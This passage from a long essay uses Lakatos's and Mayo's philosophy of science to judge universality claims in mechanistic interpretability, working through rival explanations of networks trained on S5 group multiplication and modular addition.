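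By this standard, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit would earn no credit, because astronomers had known about the 43 arcseconds for decades. Yet most physicists thought it one of the best pieces of evidence for his theory. Lakatos accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact can count as new if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. Mayo (2014) separates three senses of novelty: a fact may be new because nobody knew it, because no rival theory predicted it, or because nobody used it in constructing the hypothesis. Philosophers call the third sense use-novelty, and John Worrall has defended its importance for many years.

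Use-novelty can be hard to establish because it depends on what the researcher had in mind. Einstein tested an earlier version of his theory on Mercury in 1913 and got the wrong answer, so he cared about the result. But the idea is practical for research on networks. Suppose a researcher finds that network 7 lacks C, notices that its training stopped early, and proposes that C needs longer training. The researcher used network 7 to come up with this explanation, so it cannot also count as support. Networks that someone else trained years ago can still support the explanation if the researcher had not looked at them before proposing it.

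Mayo thinks novelty matters only as a sign of severity, and in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (1996), a chapter of her first book on error statistics, she calls the correlation between the two imperfect. A researcher who counts C in seven of ten networks and concludes that seven of these ten have C has used the data to construct the claim, yet with a perfect detector the claim could hardly be wrong. Conversely, a prediction can be new but so vague that almost any result would agree with it. *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments* defends use-novelty against her, arguing that scientists should, under specific conditions, prefer use-novel data at first sight. That preference seems a sensible default for interpretability, because anyone can check from dated records whether a network was used to form a hypothesis, whereas researchers may dispute how severe a test is.

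### Earning an excuse

Lakatos gives every programme the same right to protect its core, but the psychologist Paul Meehl thought a theory should earn this right. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he argued that a theory is worth defending after a failure if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. The prediction of Neptune's position was a success of this kind, since a random guess along the band of sky where planets move would come within one degree of the planet about once in 180 tries. After that success, Newtonians could reasonably keep defending their theory when Mercury's orbit did not fit it. A universality claim that has only predicted "some similarity" between networks has not earned the same defence.

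Meehl, himself a psychologist, complained in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology are neither refuted nor confirmed but fade away as people lose interest, partly because researchers rely too much on significance tests. A prediction that two groups will differ by some unstated amount runs little risk of being refuted.

In the 2010s, many well-known psychology findings failed to replicate, and psychologists had to decide whether those failures could be explained away. Some of the original researchers blamed hidden moderators, which are unnoticed differences in culture, wording or setting that switch an effect on or off. This was a reasonable suspicion, because behaviour does depend on context. But any two experiments differ somehow, so researchers could offer this explanation for any failure. The explanation could still be tested,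 because if the setting switches an effect on and off, the effect should appear in some laboratories and not in others. A project that repeated 28 findings across 36 countries, and confirmed about half of them, found little variation between sites for most of the findings that failed.

Defenders of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, did name a moderator. After a 2016 study in 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero, Roy Baumeister, who had introduced the idea, and his colleague Kathleen Vohs replied that the study's computer task was a poor one, which implied that a better task would bring the effect back. Vohs then led a new study in 36 laboratories, using procedures that specialists in the subject had helped to choose, and the effect was again close to zero. In Lakatos's terms, the reply was theoretically but not empirically progressive, like the proposal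 of the planet Vulcan. It was still much better than appealing to an unnamed moderator, because researchers learned something from its failure.

Interpretability researchers have less excuse than psychologists for leaving a moderator unnamed, because they can retrain a network from the same seed with one setting changed, while psychologists can't rerun a person's life with a different upbringing.

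### How long to wait

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that these standards have no force without a deadline, and that any deadline would be arbitrary. He asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover.

Lakatos replied that his criteria are for appraising programmes, not for deciding what scientists should work on. He allowed researchers to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing. Feyerabend thought this conceded the argument, since standards that never require anyone to stop are hard to distinguish from no standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and regards the problem as open.

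It also describes an embarrassing case in which Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's encouragement, judged in 1974 that the programme attributing group differences in IQ to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in IQ between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's criteria allow for such reversals, but a funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have stopped funding the wrong programme.

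The objection is weaker against a single rescue than against a whole programme. Nobody can say when to abandon the idea that networks converge, but a researcher who says that C needs longer training can also say how much longer. Small networks also train quickly, so a claim about them should get less time to find support than the hypothesis that Vulcan existed, because astronomers could search for that planet properly only during a total eclipse.

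### Where Lakatos and Mayo disagree

Suppose researchers have found C in ten networks out of ten and then find it in ninety more. Lakatos would treat the new cases as more white swans, which repeat a known result and don't advance the programme, but Mayo would count them as much better evidence. With a perfect detector, she could claim at a severity of 0.95 that more than 97% of networks have C, compared with more than 74% after the first ten.

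Mayo and Lakatos also differ on how to judge a claim that has been narrowed after a counterexample. A defender might restrict the claim to networks with more than two layers, train twenty new ones and find C in all of them. Mayo would accept that the narrower claim is well tested (more than 86% of such networks have C, at the same severity). Lakatos would point out that the defender now claims less and has discovered nothing new. Both are right, so a paper that reports such a result should also say that the claim was narrowed.

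Lakatos is more lenient than Mayo about predictions that succeed by luck. If a programme makes twenty independent, surprising predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true even if the programme is wrong, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Lakatos requires only occasional confirmation, so he might well count this programme as progressive after a single success. Mayo would also want to know how the other nineteen predictions turned out.

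Mayo and Lakatos disagree most sharply about failed tests. If a perfect detector finds C in none of ten networks, Mayo can conclude that C is uncommon, even if nobody has a better theory. Lakatos held that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", one that explains the old theory's successes and predicts more. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it, and argued that Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory but only Einstein's theory led physicists to reject it.

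Mayo's standard is better for a claim about a particular circuit, because the claim is narrow enough to test and waiting for a rival before rejecting it would protect it for no good reason. Her standard helps less in deciding whether to continue a whole line of research, because no single experiment can settle that. A record of successful and unsuccessful predictions is more informative for that decision, and Lakatos at least explains how to interpret one.

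### Has the whole field failed to deliver?

Some critics think mechanistic interpretability itself is the programme to give up. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that more than a decade of work has produced repeated excitement and almost no returns. They list methods that disappointed:

- Images that were meant to show what a neuron detects often looked strange, and many neurons responded to several unrelated things.
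- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset.
- DeepMind spent months on one circuit in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the explanation became less accurate when the task format changed slightly.
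- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind made them a lower priority.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt the assumption behind all this work, that a network reasons by processes a person could follow. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

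Defenders of the field disagree on how to reply. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, favours working on real models and judging methods by their practical results, even when understanding is partial. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends a long-term bet on complete circuits, because a deeper understanding is more likely to carry over when models change. A reader who replied to the article accepted much of the criticism but blamed the use of single features as the unit of analysis. In a small language model, 13 of the 15 features that the reader's team tested had almost no effect when removed. Of five groups of features that were active together, three had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is a rescue in Lakatos's sense, and it needs confirmation in another model because the team turned to groups after single features had failed in this one.

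Lakatos's criteria do not settle the dispute, but they clarify what each side would have to prove. The critics need more than a list of abandoned methods, because replacing parts of the protective belt is normal. They would have to show that the replacements predicted nothing new, or that the predictions failed. Some of their examples come close, especially saliency maps, where the test looks like one that could not have failed. Most of the others concern usefulness, and a programme can make good predictions for years before anybody has a use for them.

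The defenders need confirmed predictions, and they have some. *Verdicts*, a guide from the Mechanistic Validity project, uses Lakatos's distinction to grade claims about mechanisms. A claim that explains only the data that suggested it ranks low, and the top grade requires, among other things, a quantitative prediction that researchers confirmed after stating it. The guide gives that grade to an account of how a small network does modular addition, but places most published circuits on the second of its five levels, where removing the circuit changes the behaviour and little else is established. The programme has therefore made progress in toy networks, but much less in large ones. Gao's bet depends on the shelter that Lakatos would give a young programme "for a while". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a more specific timescale in April 2025, when he hoped for something like an MRI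 scan for AI within five to ten years.

Universality is not necessarily part of this programme's hard core, because researchers could conclude that each network has its own circuits and still believe that people can understand those circuits. A failed universality claim is therefore weak evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott's wider charge. The field's failures elsewhere also do not show that networks have different circuits.

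### Questions to put to a rescue

When someone explains away a network that lacks a supposedly universal feature or circuit, a reader can ask:

- Which assumption is the defender changing, and is there any reason to doubt it apart from this failure?
- What does the repaired claim predict that the original did not, and does the prediction follow from the repair?
- Has anyone tested that prediction on networks that played no part in suggesting it, and how many other predictions did they try?
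- Does the claim now cover fewer networks, or a looser kind of similarity, than it did before?
- Which precise predictions has the claim already got right?
- What result, and by what date, would make the defender give up this explanation?

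## Two explanations of the same group-multiplication networks

Some of the most thorough work on universality concerns networks that combine permutations, which are rearrangements of objects. Suppose a red, a green and a blue cup stand in a row, in that order. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two gives green, blue, red. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives blue, red, green. The 120 permutations of five objects, together with the rule for combining them, form the group S₅. The network receives two of these permutations and has to pick the one that has the same effect as applying both in succession. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can check the network's answer for every one.

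Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on this task. The networks soon memorised the pairs in their training data, and much later they quite suddenly began to get the other pairs right. Three teams have since given three different explanations of what such networks learn, although all of them could inspect every weight.

### Multiplying matrices

A representation assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, from which all its others can be built. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation assigns a different 4 × 4 matrix to each of the 120 permutations.

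Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of its two inputs.
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined permutation.
3. For each candidate answer c, it multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum, the character, is the candidate's score.

If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. In the standard representation, the correct answer scores 4 and no other candidate scores more than 2. In the sign representation, the correct answer scores 1, but so do 59 wrong ones, so a network cannot identify the correct answer from the sign representation alone.

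Their evidence came mainly from one network. Its output scores correlated with the characters of the standard representation (0.77) and the sign representation (0.51), and with no others. These two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with an approximation built from only these two characters, the loss fell by 70%.

The weights supported the same conclusion. The tables that convert permutations into numbers used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions. Sixteen of these correspond to the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one to the permutation's sign.

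Chughtai and colleagues then looked at the neurons and found that seven dealt with the sign representation, 119 dealt with the standard representation, and two were never active. They could reconstruct the matrix ρ(ab) almost perfectly from the activations, although the matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard-representation neurons. Most of the remaining variance reflected the two inputs separately.

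Finally, they removed parts of the computation. Deleting the standard ρ(ab) component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Deleting parts that the algorithm doesn't need did not raise the loss and sometimes lowered it.

To test universality, the team trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each. They found the same signs of the algorithm throughout, which they counted as support for weak universality. The evidence on strong universality was less favourable. In 50 runs on S₅ that differed only in seed, most networks used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used more and the selection varied. The researchers had expected the networks to prefer smaller matrices, but they did not consistently do so. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, even though both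 use 4 × 4 matrices and standard-sign performs better for weights of the same overall size.

### Tracking where each object goes

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the experiment for permutations of five and six objects and concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. On their account, a typical neuron detects whether, say, the object in place 1 ends up in place 5. That depends only on where the first permutation sends the object and which place the second permutation moves to place 5. The object reaches place 5 exactly when these two places are the same. The 24 permutations of five objects that send place 1 to place 3 form a coset, and so do the 24 that move place 2 to place 5.

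The neuron can compare the two places by addition. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it sends the object to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes the same number with the opposite sign for the place it draws from. If the places match, the contributions cancel. A nonzero total means that the object does not end up in place 5, so an active neuron rules out every answer that would put it there. An inactive neuron is ambiguous because the network replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU. A partner neuron with all the signs reversed is active when the original total is negative. The 25 combinations of starting and finishing place together identify the permutation.

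Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For each neuron, they searched all the group's subgroups (156 in S₅) for the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's values. A search that wide could find accidental matches, but in a typical run it found almost none until the network learned the task. After that, most neurons were nearly constant within each coset. When they deleted the neurons that did not fit this pattern, 126 of the 128 S₅ networks lost no accuracy.

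Much of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. In the standard representation, a candidate's character is the number of objects it puts in the same place as the correct answer does, minus one. A network that adds up facts about where objects go will therefore produce scores that correlate with characters. The deletion results also fit, since the same components are essential under both accounts.

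Stander and colleagues could not find the lookup tables of matrices or the matrix multiplication, again except for the sign. The reconstructed matrices do not settle this disagreement, because weighted sums of the 25 facts about places give the standard matrix. A researcher could therefore recover ρ(ab) from a network that never multiplied two matrices. Hu and colleagues make this distinction between information present in a network and information the network uses.

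Training with more seeds would not have helped to choose between the two accounts. Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs are decent evidence that certain patterns recur on S₅, but a network that tracked cosets would also show those patterns every time.

Whether two networks count as having the same circuit depends on which explanation is used. Stander and colleagues found neurons that tracked cosets of the same ten-member subgroup but matched one representation in some runs and another in others. These are different circuits, and count against strong universality, if networks multiply matrices, but they are the same circuit if networks track cosets.

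The coset account has a narrower reach, since cosets cannot be the common principle behind all seven of Chughtai and colleagues' groups. One of those groups was addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity, so it has no useful cosets to track.

### The same interventions where cosets are impossible

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by intervening on their 128 S₅ networks and comparing the results with its predictions. Swapping the tables for the first and second input should ruin performance, because the two hold different cosets. Reversing the signs of both contributions should do no harm, since matching values still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin performance. Adding random noise that pushes totals upwards should do more damage than noise that pushes them downwards.

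One prediction was that replacing ReLU with absolute value would lower the loss, because a neuron and its sign-reversed partner together compute the absolute value of the total. The replacement reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues called this "a very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict.

All the predictions came true. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then made the same interventions on 128 networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

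| Intervention | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the two input tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
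| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Every intervention moved performance in the same direction as before, so the results matched the coset account even though it was false here. This is about as direct a check of the tests' severity as possible.

Wu and colleagues could also explain why replacing ReLU with absolute value lowered the loss. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of its absolute value. In the circuits they found, the x/2 terms add up to zero across neurons, so only the absolute values matter. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the network's scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Doubling the scores should reduce a small loss to roughly its square. The modulo-53 networks had an original loss of 0.0711, and its square is about 0.005, close to the 0.0045 in the table.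 Any algorithm in which the x/2 terms cancel would give a similar result, whether or not it uses cosets.

The matrix account had not predicted the improvement, but the improvement did not count against the account either, because Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU worked.

A defender of the coset account could reply that the two tasks differ, and that an S₅ network using some other algorithm might have failed these tests. That is possible, but the defender would need to produce such a network, or at least argue how it would behave. Wu and colleagues conclude that the interventions could have given strong evidence against the coset account, but that passing them is only weak evidence for it.

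### Vectors that trade places

Wu and colleagues combine the two earlier explanations. They agree with Chughtai and colleagues that each neuron uses a single representation, and with Stander and colleagues that its values are constant on cosets. A neuron can have both properties only if its weights come from what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. For permutations of four objects, the corners of a tetrahedron form a ρ-set, because every permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. For permutations of five objects, the standard representation has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

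Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, b and b′. Apart from a scaling factor, a complete circuit gives candidate z this score for inputs x and y:

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)],

where the sum covers every pair and a is a fixed vector. The permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is what remains of z after undoing x and y. If z is correct, nothing remains, and the first factor is largest when b and b′ are the same vector. In that case the second factor is zero, so the circuit subtracts nothing for these pairs. For a wrong candidate the large values fall on pairs of different vectors, where the second factor may be positive, and the candidate loses points.

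This also explains why some representations appear in trained networks more often than others, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest ρ-set for the related standard-sign representation has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons, and the networks had only 128. According to Wu and colleagues, ranking the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches their ranking by frequency across seeds, while ranking them by matrix size does not. They already knew the frequencies, but they worked out the circuit from the weights, so the success can count as new in Lakatos's later sense.

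### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross, one of the team, had developed with others. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A program called a verifier receives the weights and the explanation, and works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
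2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. It calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

The resulting figure is a lower bound on accuracy that holds even if the explanation is wrong, though a bad explanation can only produce a low bound. The method must also be faster than brute force, or the explanation has contributed nothing. Under the ρ-set account, the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so an idealised network that gets one pair right gets them all right by the same margin, and step 2 needs only a single calculation.

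Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network on average and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and gave a lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. The coset verifier's bound was 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many deviated from the explanation. In some, the vector *a* varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7%. This figure shows how well the explanation works where it applies, but it should not replace the first figure as evidence of universality, because the researchers identified the faults by studying failures. The exclusions are not arbitrary,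 though, because both faults are visible in the weights. Networks in which *a* varied also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

The evidence for universality is mixed, even among networks that differ only in seed. All the networks had neurons that each used one representation and were constant on cosets, but only 55 of 100 combined those neurons in the way Wu and colleagues describe. If inspection caught every deviation, this result supports the claim that more than about 46% of such networks contain the full mechanism, at a severity of 0.95. It gives little support to the claim that most of them do, and it rules out the claim that all of them do.

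An empty bound is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues say. The coset account leaves many details of the weights open, and their verifier uses the worst case for each, so a less conservative verifier might have given a better bound. Wu and colleagues did try to be fair, for example by training networks without a bias term that Stander and colleagues' account does not mention, but the bound remained zero. The 0% bound shows that nobody has turned the coset account into a guarantee, but it does not refute the account. A tight bound is much more informative, since an explanation that misdescribed the weights would be unlikely to produce one.

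### How many explanations can fit one network?

The S₅ dispute arose because two teams happened to study the same task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A".

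The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try deleting every possible combination of its parts, and they found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. A match counted only if intervening on the neurons always changed the output exactly as changing that step would change the algorithm's answer. They found 159 such matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

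As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. XOR is also a simple task with four possible inputs, whereas an explanation of S₅ has to fit 14,400. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be different in large language models, but think anyone who expects it to disappear there should explain why.

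They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control one network, but it matters a great deal for universality. If each of two networks has thousands of acceptable explanations, one researcher can probably find a pair that match and report a shared circuit, while another could pick a pair that differ and report the opposite. Choosing the sparsest circuit would reduce the number of candidates, but in these experiments it still left more than one.

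### Why these circuits form

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, with rank-one weights. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for sequences of two or more group elements and describes it as essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' ρ-sets. This is valuable support because it comes from the mathematics of training rather than from another inspection of the same weights.

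The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the network uses a squaring activation function instead of the S₅ networks' ReLU, that it sees every input pair during training, and that its outputs start out small. Stating such conditions makes a universality claim easier to judge when a counterexample turns up, as happened with Marchetti and colleagues. Their theory requires an activation function with a squared term when the network combines two elements, and a cubed term when it combines three. Most of the functions they tried behaved as expected. Two exceptions were tanh with two elements and GeLU with three, where the networks seemed to learn several representations at once. Both functions lack the required term, so the theory gives a reason to exclude them, much as Lakatos recommended.

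Neither paper fully explains which representations a given network will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, notes that researchers still discover this only after training. He et al. found that representations with larger matrices occupy a larger share of neurons in wide networks, because random starting weights give them an initial advantage. Marchetti et al. found that networks tend to learn smaller representations first. These findings are compatible because a representation learned later can still end up with more neurons.

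Work on wide networks suggests that some of the variation between seeds may occur because the networks have too few neurons to learn every representation. For groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, He and colleagues prove that each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the non-trivial representations. In their experiment with 1,024 neurons and a group of 15 elements, they found all of these representations in nearly equal numbers. Two networks that wide would both contain the full set, so their features would match even with different seeds. If the same holds for S₅, strong universality could fail at 128 neurons and come much closer to being true at several thousand. Researchers could check this by retraining the original networks at a range of widths.

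## Modular addition: a counterexample and its reinterpretation

Chughtai and colleagues developed the matrix account of group multiplication by adapting techniques from work on a simpler task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo a prime. Transformers are the architecture behind language models, and their attention layers move information between positions in the input. Later in 2023 another team reported networks that do modular addition by a different method, and the result became an influential counterexample to universality. In 2025 a group led from McGill University published two replies. The first treated both methods as versions of one algorithm, and the second denied that one of them occurs naturally.

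### Adding angles on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers usually train networks with a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, and the network has to pick the right answer from all the possible results.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, measured clockwise from the top. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. This method later became known as Clock.

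The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and adding angles in that form takes multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

The weighted sums in an ordinary layer can't multiply one input's cosine by the other's. Attention can, because the weight it gives to each position itself depends on the input. Candidate c then gets the score

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p,

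where p is the modulus and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The right answer scores 1. With p = 59 and k = 1 its neighbours score 0.994, which leaves little room for error, so the network adds up scores from several frequencies. A wrong answer that comes close at one frequency usually does badly at another. Nanda and colleagues checked this reading by removing particular frequency components from the network.

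### Finding the midpoint instead

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59. Model B had standard attention. Model A's attention was fixed to give both inputs equal weight, which left the model no obvious way to multiply. Both models learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but Model A seemed to use the circles differently.

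In what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction but almost at the rim, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction. Every pair that adds up to 1 on this clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to identify the line nearest the midpoint or, equivalently, the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it.

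Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since 15° doubled is 30°, the position of 1, and 195° doubled is 390°, which is the same position. This step doesn't require multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

The weakness of the method is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all end up there, although their sums are 8, 10 and 0. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and they get weak scores:

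Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock. The second is the Clock score.

### How different were the two models?

If the formulas are right, the correct answer's score should depend on the difference between the inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this with distance irrelevance, the ratio of the score's variation among input pairs with the same difference to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference accounts for nearly all the variation. Model A had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

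Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of nudging the first input's position and nudging the second's. A network that uses only the midpoint should respond the same way to both nudges, whereas a Clock generally won't. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for Model A and 33% for Model B. This evidence is weaker than it looks because giving both inputs equal attention probably builds some of the symmetry into Model A.

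Zhong and colleagues also reduced Model A's representation of the numbers to one circle at a time and compared the model's scores with the two formulas. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas share a factor, so each partly fits scores produced by the other. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and found that the other explained 81% of their variance. Someone who fitted only the Clock formula to Model A could therefore have reported a fairly good fit to an algorithm that the network was not using.

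With a single circle left, Model A got 32.8% of its sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as one would expect from midpoints near the centre. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, Model B got every sum right, while Model A got 91.4% right.

Zhong and colleagues could move between the two types by adjusting how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks with little attention mostly looked like Pizzas and those with more looked like Clocks. The transition was fairly sharp and came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. But most runs fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles. Others placed them along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those for future study.

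Models A and B have different architectures, so comparing them does not test whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same circuit. But Zhong and colleagues also report that changing the starting weights can lead to a different algorithm. Restricting the claim to a single architecture would therefore not have made strong universality hold. The McGill group nevertheless defended the broad claim that even networks with different architectures converge.

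### One algorithm with two implementations

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders of a whole number from 0 to 90 on division by 7 and 13 determine the number. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainders 3 and 10. The theorem lets one split a large modular sum into smaller ones and combine the answers.

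McCracken and colleagues first hypothesized that networks do exactly this when the modulus has factors. Early results were encouraging because the networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus. But a network often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds behaved similarly. The researchers then loosened the hypothesis.

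The exact version uses cosets. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron with frequency 3 that responds most strongly to 0 responds equally to 4 and 8, and these three numbers form a coset. A neuron with frequency 5 that responds most strongly to 0 responds equally to no other number, but it responds nearly as strongly to 5 and 7, which are next to 0 when one goes round the clock in steps of five. McCracken and colleagues call any run of neighbours in such an ordering an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, a network takes a few frequencies, uses neurons at each frequency to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adds up the results. The right answer gets the highest total because it is the only one that scores well at every frequency.

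They compare this template to a standard method for searching a graph, which a programmer can implement with either a linked list or a queue. On this view, Clock and Pizza circuits are two ways to implement the same template. The first reply therefore amounts to a defence of weak universality, because it accepted that Zhong and colleagues' networks might work differently inside but argued that they still share a higher-level algorithm.

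The account also came with a prediction. If a network chooses m frequencies at random from those available modulo n, the right answer will, with probability at least ρ, lead every rival by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Five frequencies are enough to give a lead of one tenth with 90% probability when the modulus n is 59, and nine are enough when n is a hundred times larger. McCracken and colleagues therefore predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus. They trained networks on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes, and logarithmic curves fitted the frequency counts very closely.

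### Could the abstract algorithm have failed?

Once neurons were known to follow sine waves, the claim that they respond to approximate cosets could hardly have failed, because any such wave is positive on some run of neighbours and the definition allows runs of any length. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem. They also found a few neurons with half-integer frequencies, which contradicted earlier theories but still fitted their theory.

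What could have failed is the claim about waves. In their model, a "simple" neuron has an input of the form

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂),

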